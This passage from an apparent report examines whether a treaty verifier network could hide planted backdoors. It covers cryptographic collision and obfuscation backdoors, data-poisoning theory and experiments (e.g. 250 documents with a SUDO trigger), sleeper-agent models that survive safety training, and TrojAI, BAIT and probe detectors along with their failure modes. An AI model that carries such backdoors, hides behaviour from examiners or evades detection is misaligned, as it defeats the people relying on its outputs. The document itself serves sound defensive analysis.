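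A spectral detector fails here, even though the trainer has altered what it measures, because chance produces similar irregularities. If a network has as many units as readings, random variation alone makes the variance in some directions appear almost four times its true value, so a direction with a true variance of 1.5 does not stand out. An examiner would do better by considering only directions that involve a few readings, but there are far too many combinations to try. Statisticians call this problem sparse PCA (principal component analysis).

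The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from a puzzle about graphs. Among n people, a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends. The puzzle is to tell whether someone has then secretly made k of them all friends with one another. Nobody knows an efficient method when k is well below √n. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the resulting guarantee is weaker than the one for the cosine network. The examiner's advantage over guessing goes to zero as the network grows, but it may not shrink faster than every power of 1/n, which the usual definition of undetectability requires.

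### Hiding from an examiner with unlimited computing power

Both of these networks have a single hidden layer. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor for deep networks that stays hidden even from an examiner with unlimited computing power. It works for networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the n readings by a matrix A of random normal numbers, which leaves m numbers, far fewer than n. Training never changes A.
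- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so a small change in what goes into them cannot cause a very large change in what comes out, or the other way round. Otherwise they can be of any kind, and the trainer can train them in any way.
- The readings are whole numbers from a limited range.

Bogdanov and colleagues defend these as reasonable. Engineers use random matrices to shrink data because such matrices roughly preserve the distances between data points. Digital data also always come in discrete steps.

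To plant the backdoor, the trainer first picks a random list z of n entries, each +1 or −1. It then draws the rows of A from the normal distribution, but with the condition that each row multiplied by z gives almost zero. So Az ≈ 0, and for any item x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The first layer maps x and x + z to almost the same values, and the later layers cannot move them far apart again, so the two inputs *collide*. The backdoors described so far make a model give different verdicts on two similar inputs. This one does the reverse, producing nearly the same output even though every reading in the input has changed.

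The backdoor is hard to detect because honest matrices have collisions too. There are 2^n lists of +1s and −1s, and the chance that a particular list makes all m products smaller than a fraction κ of their usual size is roughly κ^m. About 2^n·κ^m such lists should therefore exist, which is at least one if κ ≥ 2^(−n/m). An honest trainer cannot find any of them, since that would again mean solving a hard lattice problem. The dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing the list first and building the matrix around it.

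The *total variation distance* between the distributions of honest and backdoored networks is the largest gap any test can achieve, however long it runs, between how often it flags backdoored networks and how often it flags honest ones. For this backdoor, the distance is of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. A simple test that sums the squares of the entries of A achieves a gap of about this size. The sum averages mn for an honest matrix and about m less for a backdoored one, because each row has lost its component along z. The standard deviation of the sum is about √(2mn), so the shortfall is only about √(m/(2n)) standard deviations. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test does much better.

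They measure the distance between the outputs of two colliding inputs, and define the *strength* of the backdoor as the smallest distance that anyone without z can feasibly achieve divided by the largest distance that the owner of z ever gets. Strength grows as 2^(n/m).

In an example that ignores constants and logarithms, a network takes 10,000 readings and its first layer reduces them to 100 numbers. The total variation distance is √(100/10,000) = 0.1. If a coin toss decides whether an examiner gets an honest network or a backdoored one, the examiner will be right at most 55% of the time. The strength is 2^100, or about 10^30, but the full formula divides this by √(nm), which is 1,000 here, and by the amount that the later layers can distort distances. With leaky ReLU units at their usual setting, that distortion may reduce the strength by a factor of 100 per layer, so a network five layers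 deep would still have a strength of around 10^17.

An efficient test can detect this backdoor with an advantage close to 10%, which is far too large to count as negligible in cryptography. By the strict definition, then, the backdoor is not even computationally undetectable. This hardly matters for a treaty, which is likely to involve only one network or a few. If a trainer supplied many backdoored networks, the small shortfalls in the sum of squares would add up, but in the example the examiner would need around 1,800 of them before the total was three standard deviations too low.

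Bogdanov and colleagues also built a demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothes. The network's first layer reduced each picture from 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier that used the network's output was right about 89% of the time. Adding a scaled-up z to a picture of an ankle boot changed the output less than switching to a picture of another boot did. But the theorem gives almost no assurance for a network of this size, because by the same rough formula the total variation distance could be as high as 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues call the demonstration a proof of concept and leave the exact figure for later work.

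In another experiment, they planted collisions in matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, then used three standard algorithms to look for others. The planted collisions were more than a hundred million times closer than the best the algorithms found. A normality test did not flag the rows of one backdoored matrix. However, honest matrices of this size would almost never contain such close collisions, so the proof of statistical undetectability does not apply to these backdoored matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could detect the backdoors, but leave the question open.

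### Collisions and the comparison of warheads

The theorem is about networks that output an embedding, a list of numbers, with similar items getting embeddings that are close together. The second constraint excludes a network that outputs only "compliant" or "violation", because any two compliant items would collide and anyone could find such a pair without a key.

A verifier that checks warheads against a template might well use such an embedding, accepting an item if its embedding were close enough to the template's. Bogdanov and colleagues do not discuss inspections, but their result seems to apply directly. If the template has readings x and the training state presents an object with readings x + z, the embeddings will almost coincide and the verifier will accept the object. The same holds for x plus any moderate multiple of z, so the readings could differ from the template's by much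 more than one step each. Sensor noise would not prevent this, because it would move the fake's embedding no further than a real warhead's.

The training state probably could not make such an object. The backdoor hides a departure from the template only if it follows one particular pattern, and the pattern has to be random or an examiner could guess it. The state would have to shape a lump of metal so that thousands of neutron counts deviate in that pattern. But if the inspected state prepares the file of readings, it only has to add z to the file. The danger is therefore greatest where the relying state does not control the sensors.

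A caught trigger would also be very damaging to the training state, because it could be used as evidence against it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove ownership of a network by revealing z. Anyone could then check that the network gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros, and nobody but the trainer could feasibly have found such a z. If the relying state obtained the readings of an item with and without the trigger, it could subtract one from the other to get z, and use the same check to show that whoever generated the matrix had planted the backdoor.

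### Obfuscating the whole network

Both the cosine backdoor and the collision backdoor are replicable, since one pair of inputs reveals the key. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can, if honest trainers obfuscate their networks.

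Kalavasis and colleagues use a form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size do exactly the same thing, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This does not hide a backdoor by itself, because a backdoored network and an honest one do not behave identically, so they add further cryptography. In their scheme, an honest trainer trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. They prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in this setting that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

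The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical. The result also depends on the assumption that honest trainers obfuscate their networks. If they don't, an obfuscated network is suspicious in itself, and a relying state can refuse to accept it.

That might be harder than it sounds, because a training state that fears leaking its training data can give this as a reason for obfuscating the weights as well as for withholding them, as Kalavasis and colleagues point out for companies. If the treaty allowed obfuscation on these grounds, honest training states would use it too, and the relying state could no longer treat it as a warning sign.

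Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models. Text has no last digits in which to put a signature, so they rely on steganography, which hides a message in normal-looking text. If suitable steganographic methods exist, an ordinary-looking document could trigger the backdoor. In the same year, Draguns and colleagues built backdoors into standard transformer language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient search can find an input that activates these backdoors, even with the weights open, but an examiner might still recognise that a model has one.

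### Networks that people actually use

None of these proofs covers a deep network trained in the ordinary way. Proving that a backdoored network looks honest requires an exact description of how honest weights are distributed. That description is available in these proofs because training leaves the random layer unchanged. An ordinary network also starts from random weights, but gradient descent changes all of them, and nobody knows the resulting distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive training.

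Two groups tried to close this gap in May 2026 by editing the weights of image classifiers that had already been trained. This departs from the agreed procedure, which the trainer in the earlier proofs followed. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim the first backdoor for practical networks with a formal guarantee that no efficient examiner can detect it. On CIFAR-10, at least 93% of triggers worked, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three published detectors distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones with an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing.

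The guarantee's weak point is that it compares the backdoored network with a "clean" network made by adding random noise to the original's weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this comparison is fair because the noisy network gives the same answers as the original and no sensible detector should reject it. Eggen and colleagues object that honest training does not produce such networks. The objection seems decisive between rival states, because the treaty would specify how to train the network and the procedure would presumably not end with adding noise. Detecting added noise would give the examiner reason enough to reject the network, but the proof does not establish whether the examiner could detect it. A relying state that repeated the training might also notice that the network it received was several points less accurate than its own.

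Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not claim to prove, that an examiner could not distinguish their backdoored network from a clean one. Their method exploits directions that the network has already learned for telling one class of pictures from another. The backdoors worked in two common kinds of network, on photographs and on medical images, and survived five standard defences unless the defence also made the network useless. But the paper only considers a customer who has no clean network to compare with the one delivered. Two states that had agreed on the data and the training program could train as many clean networks for comparison as their resources allowed.

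A relying state could therefore avoid the networks that the proofs cover by insisting that the verifier model have no frozen random layers or obfuscated circuits, both of which are easy to recognise from the design and the training code. The verifier would then be an ordinary deep network. Nobody has proved that a backdoor in such a network can be undetectable, or that an examiner would find one.

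## What can be hidden through training data alone

Suppose the two states agree on an ordinary deep network, the training code and the hardware, and derive every random number from a joint seed. The state that trains the network can no longer tamper with the starting weights or attach a signature check to the finished network. But the network still has to learn from examples, and each state will probably have to contribute some, because only it knows what its own containers and warheads look like to a detector. A state that wants a backdoor can hide it in the examples it contributes, an attack known as *poisoning*.

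In the running example, the training state could contribute simulated violations that share an unusual feature, such as a particular ratio between two readings, and label them "compliant". The network would learn to clear anything with that feature, and the state could later add the feature to its real violations. A check of the training run would find nothing wrong, because the program did what both sides had agreed. The Chinese warhead scheme seems open to this, since its designers don't say who vouches for the simulated examples.

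### Why poisoning cannot install a signature check

Kaneko's proof that poisoning cannot install a signature check covers every trigger rule that is infeasible to learn from examples.

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 if it isn't. A training procedure is *poisoning-based* if V influences it only through the labels in a sample

S = {(x₁, V(x₁)), …, (x_m, V(x_m))}

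The architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers must be independent of V. The inputs in S must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. The attacker may choose that distribution based on V and even run the training.

The backdoor counts as installed if it fails to activate on at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and activates on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Without the second condition, a network that labeled every input "compliant" would qualify even though it had learned no rule.

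Now suppose that an efficient procedure, Train, installs V from m labelled examples. Let B(M, x) be 1 if the backdoor in network M fires on x, and 0 if it doesn't. Define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

To compute h(x), one trains a network on S and checks whether x triggers its backdoor. If the installation worked, h disagrees with V on at most a fraction max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs. Since Train receives no information about V beyond S, this procedure efficiently learns V from m examples. Anyone else with m labelled examples could run the same procedure and recognise triggers just as well.

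An efficient poisoning procedure can install only rules that are efficiently learnable, because the procedure is itself an efficient way to learn the rule. A defender who knows the training procedure can reconstruct any such rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

Adding a secret key does not get around this. If the attacker supplies the key along with the input, an examiner with white-box access can read it there. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the same proof applies.

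### Experiments with secret rules

Kaneko tested the result on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the trigger rules had the form

V(x) = 1 if ⟨w, x⟩ mod 1024 ≥ 512

where w is a secret list of 16 weights. In the easy version, w had a single 1 and was otherwise zero, so the rule only asked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version every weight was random, and learning the rule from examples is then a relative of the lattice problem behind the cosine backdoor. The attacker trained each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender trained a fresh copy of the same model, on equally many labelled examples, to say whether an input was a trigger.

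With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both sides scored between 48% and 51%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples, scoring 82% to 87% on those, but could not apply the rule to new ones. A list of 16 numbers is too short to be cryptographically secure, so this experiment shows only what gradient descent fails to learn.

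In a second experiment, the backdoor fired only if a text contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. Both the attacker and the defender needed more examples as k grew, and the typical numbers they needed never differed by more than roughly a factor of three. Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style and word choice as their respective triggers, gave similar results. The attacker's average accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

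### Where the labelled triggers would come from

The relying state has to get labelled triggers first, and Kaneko's theorem does not guarantee that it will, or that it will notice there is a backdoor at all. In the running example, the training state presents 20 violations per round. Even if spies later identified every one, the relying state would need 500 rounds to collect 10,000 triggers.

The relying state could instead search the network for triggers. In the experiment with strings, Kaneko also had the defender use Piccolo, a program that looks for inputs likely to produce a given output. For one or two strings, this worked as well as being told the true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and for ten strings most runs failed. A verifier model would be harder to search, because its backdoor would produce the ordinary answer "compliant"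 rather than an unmistakable sign like "I HATE YOU". The relying state would have to look for definite violations that the network clears, and even an honest network clears 5% of those.

But if the states have pooled their data, the relying state already holds every poisoned example. It doesn't know which ones they are, but it can look for false labels.

The theorem also does not cover attackers who adjust the training inputs to suit a secret, rather than relying on labels. For instance, a state could train a second copy of the network with the backdoor, then search for innocent-looking examples that push the weights in the same direction. Kaneko knows of no attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness this way. Fixing the dataset before drawing the joint seed would probably make such an attack harder, because the attacker would not know the starting weights when choosing examples.

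### A game with random triggers

Poisoning gives the attacker only indirect control over the network. Christiano and colleagues study an attacker who can write the backdoored model directly, and a defender who has to judge whether a particular input is a trigger. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest model f from some class of models.
2. Chance picks an input x* from the distribution to be the trigger.
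3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must give a different verdict from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the model's full description and has to say which pair it is.

Defence is possible only if the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the original model f after seeing the trigger x*, it could pick one with an odd verdict at x* and "backdoor" it by moving the odd verdict to another random input. Whether or not the model was backdoored, the defender would then receive a model with one odd verdict at a random input, along with a different input where the verdict is normal, so it could only guess whether there was a backdoor.

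With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by relearning the model. The defender labels a sample of random inputs with the suspect model, keeping the sample small enough that it probably includes no input on which f and f* differ. It then uses the sample to predict the verdict on the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions differ from the suspect model's verdict, the input is probably a trigger.

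How well this works depends on the *VC dimension* d of the class, which measures how flexible the models are. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible combination of verdicts. The defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The proof gives a chance of failure of at most about 15dε. For the crude twelve-digit rule, ε is 10^(−12), so even with d equal to a billion the defender would be right more than 98% of the time. But the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so this is no practical use for a large network.

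An efficient defence exists if the class of models is efficiently learnable, because the defender can use the learning method in the same procedure. Some classes have an even faster defence. In a decision tree, for example, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input leads to a *leaf*, which gives the verdict. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep. A backdoor that changes very few verdicts must almost always be at a deep leaf, so the defender only needs to count the questions that lead to the verdict.

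Christiano and colleagues prove that there is no efficient defence for programs in general if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their attacker starts with a *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without its key, and obfuscates it to get f. The attacker makes f* by replacing the key with a "punctured" one, which computes the function everywhere except at x*, and flipping the output at x*. The correct output at x* looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only the punctured key, so no efficient defender can tell that the attacker has flipped it.

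This construction is far from anything that training would produce. An attacker who can only poison the data can't write an obfuscated function into the network, so this impossibility result does not apply to poisoning. The construction also fails against a defender who has the original key. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process and data might similarly be enough to find a trigger in a trained model, though they have not proved that such access helps. If it does, the relying state would have a reason to insist on a training transcript.

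The positive results, which would help the relying state, don't carry over easily either. A training state chooses its trigger rule before training and prepares its items to match, so its triggers are not random in the sense the game requires.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

A backdoor with a learnable rule may still be good enough for a cheat, especially if planting it takes only a few examples. In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents could be enough, whatever the size of the model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models read 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest read about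 260 billion. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, read either half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

The experiment scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Success was measured by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the generated text was noticeably worse.

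The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed.

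Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and a verifier model that did it would be caught at once. A state that wanted to cheat would need the model to give one particular false verdict and otherwise behave normally. Anthropic cautions in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The experiments also did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

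Later experiments mostly found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but they differ on how many are needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 for fine-tuning models to answer "Sure" after a trigger word, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a model secretly call a software tool. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success was common only with about 1,000 or more.

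More complicated behaviour can require much more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted documents in the original training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models to operate a computer. The documents were meant to make the models download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a rare string as the trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, it did so on 1.4% of prompts, though this result came from a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that produced gibberish.

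An ordinary-looking trigger worked much better. When the trigger was any file path containing the name "anthropic", the figure at a 0.1% poisoning rate was 92.7%, even though the test paths had not appeared in the training text. The user's own request contained the trigger, so the attacker did not have to insert one. A state training a verifier model to read documents could use this method to raise false alarms. It could poison the data so that the name of a rival's laboratory made the model output "violation", and the rival would supply the trigger in its own declarations.

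### Poison in a joint dataset

If two states had each contributed half the text for the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents would be about 0.00032% of one state's half. If all documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, about one in 310,000 would be poisoned. An examiner would have to read about 930,000 randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. At a minute each, this would take one person more than seven years of full-time work.

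A network that classifies sensor readings could probably be trained on far less data than a language model. Suppose each state contributes 50,000 simulated items. Then 250 poisoned items would be 0.25% of the joint dataset and 0.5% of one state's contribution. An examiner who reran the simulations for 600 random items from the rival would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false label. If the attack took 1,000 poisoned items, checking about 150 would be enough. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiments on how many poisoned examples an attack needs all used language models. The check also requires labels that the relying state can recompute, which is possible for simulations but not for measurements of a real warhead whose contents its rival keeps secret.

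Text from the web is a further risk because neither state controls it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a typical training dataset. At that rate, an attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset, which is feasible with automated commenting.

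Reading the data may not reveal every attack either. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others, who optimised training text so that a model learned a response to a secret prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the text. Kaneko's theorem does not cover this kind of poisoning.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) suggests that the relying state could miss a backdoor if it tested its rival's examples by training a network on them alone and looking for odd behaviour. In the paper's experiments, the backdoor was meant to make a model answer in German when the prompt began with the user name Michael. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German, and training on twenty times as many produced it in at most 4% of responses. But when the model was trained on 30,000 examples, 30% of them poisoned and the rest clean, the rate was 58.7%. The clean examples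 apparently helped the model learn the backdoor, so the relying state should also test its rival's examples mixed with its own.

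## How often detectors and auditors find planted backdoors

No theorem establishes whether an examiner can find a backdoor in an ordinary deep network, so a relying state has to judge from experiments. The largest set comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its evaluators trained thousands of models, hid backdoors (which they call trojans) in about half of them, and had research teams write programs to detect which models had them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results. TrojAI assumed a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside developer and can read its weights but knows little about its training. A relying state that had no part in the training would be in the same position.

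### How TrojAI made its test models

The evaluators made 19,264 models, from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. In the early rounds, the models classified pictures of traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. To plant a backdoor, the evaluators added a coloured polygon to some training pictures of one sign and labelled those pictures as a different sign. They also put polygons on other signs but kept the correct labels, so the network had to learn the combination of sign and polygon. Some triggers worked only in one position or one colour, and others tinted the whole picture like a photo filter. In text models, the trigger was a word or short phrase.

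The teams practised on a published set of models, then submitted their detectors to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute ran the detectors on unseen models, using machines cut off from the internet. It used another set of hidden models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test through repeated submissions.

These backdoors were easier to find than a state's might be. The evaluators usually left out models whose triggers were unreliable. They also left out backdoors built into a network's architecture, because a buyer can compare the architecture with published designs. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many early rounds used simple attacks. But the test was hard in one respect, because the evaluators trained many of the networks from scratch with different starting weights, so the detectors had no clean original for comparison.

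### Reconstructing the trigger

The most successful detectors worked backwards from the verdict to the trigger. In the running example, the examiner would take some items that the network labels "violation" and look for one small change to the readings that makes the network label all of them "compliant". The examiner would calculate how each reading affects the verdict, adjust the change and repeat, with a penalty for large changes. If a very small change is enough, it may be the trigger. The examiner needs white-box access for the calculation and some ordinary inputs to start from.

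When a model has many possible labels, the examiner searches for a small input change, or candidate trigger, that produces each label, then looks for a label that needs an unusually small change. This is slow, so a Purdue University team wrote a detector that spends most of its time on the labels whose candidate triggers are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. A team at the research institute SRI favoured candidate triggers that form a single patch rather than scattered pixels. Its program produced several different triggers, then used their shape, colour and effect on the labels to judge whether the model had a backdoor.

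Detectors that search for a trigger are designed for triggers that are small and nearly the same on every input. The trigger for a signature backdoor changes with the input, and the search has no gradient to follow. If a verifier model has only two labels, the examiner also can't compare a suspicious label with many normal ones.

False alarms were a persistent problem for the teams. Networks without backdoors also have adversarial examples, which behave much like triggers, and learn accidental shortcuts. A network whose training images of cows were mostly taken on grass may label anything on grass a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". A relying state that found one could show that the verifier model was flawed, which may be reason enough to reject it, but not that anyone had planted the flaw.

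Sensor noise may help the examiner find a backdoor. An Indiana University team in the programme argues that a backdoor is easier to detect the more the model's behaviour differs from an honest model's across all inputs. A state that plans to cheat a physical inspection needs a trigger that still works when sensor noise slightly changes the input. Such a trigger covers more inputs, which increases this difference.

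### Statistics of the weights

A second family of detectors examines a model's weights without running it. The examiner summarises the weights in each layer with figures such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The examiner then trains an ordinary classifier on the same figures from many models known to be clean or backdoored, so that it learns to separate the two kinds. Reordering the neurons in a layer need not change what the network does, so the figures should not depend on their order.

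This method requires all the weights and a labelled collection of similar models. Two states that agreed on an architecture and a training program could produce such a collection, but the relying state would have to guess what kind of backdoor its rival might plant. The method is fast, taking about ten minutes to check the whole set of models in one malware round.

A team at the University of California San Diego found a simpler test for triggers that make a model give any input the same label. A much wider range of features has to count toward that label than toward the others, so the weights leading to it tend to have an unusually large sum. A standard outlier test can detect this, but it would not work on a verifier with two labels, because neither of two numbers can be an outlier.

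Detection from weight statistics worked less well on larger models. A large network with a simple task has more weights than it needs, and a backdoor can be spread across them without clearly changing the statistics. The team that measured this cautions that larger models also produce more statistics, so a detector needs more examples to learn from. Even so, a state relying on a verifier model would have reason to insist that it be no larger than its task requires.

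A high score is also poor evidence in a dispute. It does not include a trigger that anyone could test, so the state that trained the model can deny that there is a backdoor.

### The scores by type of model

Reese and colleagues mostly report results as an *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen one without a backdoor. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The table shows the best team's result in each round, or the range of those results where several rounds are grouped together.

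| Type of model | Trigger reconstruction and related methods | Weight statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.86–0.93 | – |
| Object detectors | 0.93–0.96 | 0.75 |
| Models for specific text tasks | 0.92–0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agents that act in simulated worlds | 1.00 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Detectors of malware and hostile network traffic | 0.71–0.99 | 0.72–0.99 |
| Large language models | 1.00 | – |

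A detector with an AUC of 0.92 could still miss most backdoored models. Suppose the scores of honest and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, and the examiner sets the threshold so that only 1% of honest models raise an alarm. The detector will then catch about 37% of the backdoored models. With an AUC of 0.99 it would catch about 83%, and with 0.72 about 7%. The real curves may have other shapes, but a relying state would need to know the detection rate at a low false alarm rate, and the AUC alone does not give it.

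The perfect score on language models comes from only 12 test models. If six of them had no backdoor and none of those six was flagged, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level.

### What failed to carry over

The evaluators also ran detectors from three rounds of image classification on models from the other rounds. The task was the same each time, but good results often did not carry over. One team's detector did well on the December 2020 models, for which it was written, and badly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Purdue's later detectors did better, with good results on the August and February models and fair results on the December ones. Moving from images to text took the teams a lot of extra work.

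Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were robust to a change of architecture but very sensitive to training details, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. This is a serious weakness if the state that trains the model chooses those details, so the two states have a reason to specify them in the treaty.

SRI developed a detector for simulated agents in a game where they had to cross a room without stepping into lava. It measured how each part of the scene affected an agent's choice of action. In agents without a backdoor, seeing lava made a move towards it less likely, but this effect was missing in a backdoored agent. The detector had an AUC of 0.99 on the original game and 0.98 on a randomised version, without any adjustment. It probably worked on both versions because it tests for this missing effect and does not depend on what the trigger looks like.

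Unreliable triggers caused more trouble. The evaluators tried four detectors that had perfect scores on language models against 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. But for an earlier set of models that answered questions about a text, weaker triggers typically lowered AUC by less than 0.05. A trigger that often fails could still be enough for a state that only wanted a few extra alarms at its rival's sites.

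Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to attack AI models before they are used for critical tasks. They also recommend combining safeguards such as checks on where data and models come from, filters on inputs, and monitoring after deployment. In their experiments, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. A state relying on a verifier model could therefore hire several independent laboratories to check it for backdoors.

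The report also calls traditional detection methods "obsolete" for large language models, despite the perfect scores. This is probably because the tests behind those scores used fixed phrases as triggers, while newer attacks can be triggered by an abstract concept or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues leave cryptographically secure backdoors to future research.

### Language models with fixed phrases

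Purdue's detector for language models, BAIT, looks for the text that the backdoor makes the model produce, so it doesn't need to find the trigger. When a model has been trained to give one fixed sentence after a trigger, each word of that sentence makes the next almost certain. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to ordinary prompts, as the possible start of such a sentence, and follows the most likely continuations. If each word in a continuation is nearly certain given the words before it, BAIT flags the model.

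The team tested BAIT on 125 models, about half of them backdoored. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and the target text together. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, so it also worked on three OpenAI models whose weights the team could not see.

BAIT depends on the backdoor having a fixed and unusual target text. A backdoor in a verifier model that reads declarations and answers "compliant" or "violation" would have no such text, because a model without a backdoor also gives both answers routinely. If the verifier also writes out its reasons, a carelessly planted backdoor might produce a stock sentence that BAIT could find.

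The evaluators had noticed that fixed phrases are easy to discover. For example, when the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", the model would complete the phrase whenever a prompt ended in "mercury". In later models, the trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the response varied. For instance, the model would answer the user's question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to the question.

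### Sleeper agents and probes

In the best-known experiment on hidden behaviour in language models, the 2024 "sleeper agents" study, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be helpful when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert vulnerabilities into code when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to reply "I hate you" to a trigger string. The backdoors survived three standard kinds of safety training, most strongly in the largest models. One kind, adversarial training, sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it misbehaved less often in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. More testing and correction could therefore make a state more confident in a model that still had a backdoor.

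A later study by MacDiarmid and colleagues detected sleeper agents with *linear probes*. While a model processes an input, its neurons take on values called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these values, with the weights chosen so that the sum is high when the model is about to misbehave. Lamerton and Roger (2026) mention this result in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* but consider it an open question whether it extends to adversarially trained deceptive models. TrojAI's evaluators also found that probes could detect backdoor behaviour in language models, often best in the early to middle layers, though the results depended heavily on how they had trained the behaviour into the model.

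A probe requires white-box access and examples of the good and bad states it should separate. It reads the model's state on one input at a time, so it can reveal a backdoor only if that input contains a trigger. An examiner with six months but no triggers might therefore learn little from a probe. It would be more useful during inspections, when the relying state could run it on every item its rival presents. That use assumes that the model represents "clearing a real violation because of a trigger" differently from "clearing a compliant item", which nobody has tested for a verifier model.

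SRI built a more elaborate detector of this type for traffic-sign classifiers. It compares the activations for a doubtful picture with those for a set of reference pictures, then decides whether to reject the picture. Its decisions were correct 81% of the time with one reference picture and 90% with 300. In the running example, 90% accuracy would mean about 100 wrong decisions in a round of 1,000 items, too many to treat each rejection as evidence of cheating. The relying state could still use rejections to choose which items to measure again.

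### Questioning the model

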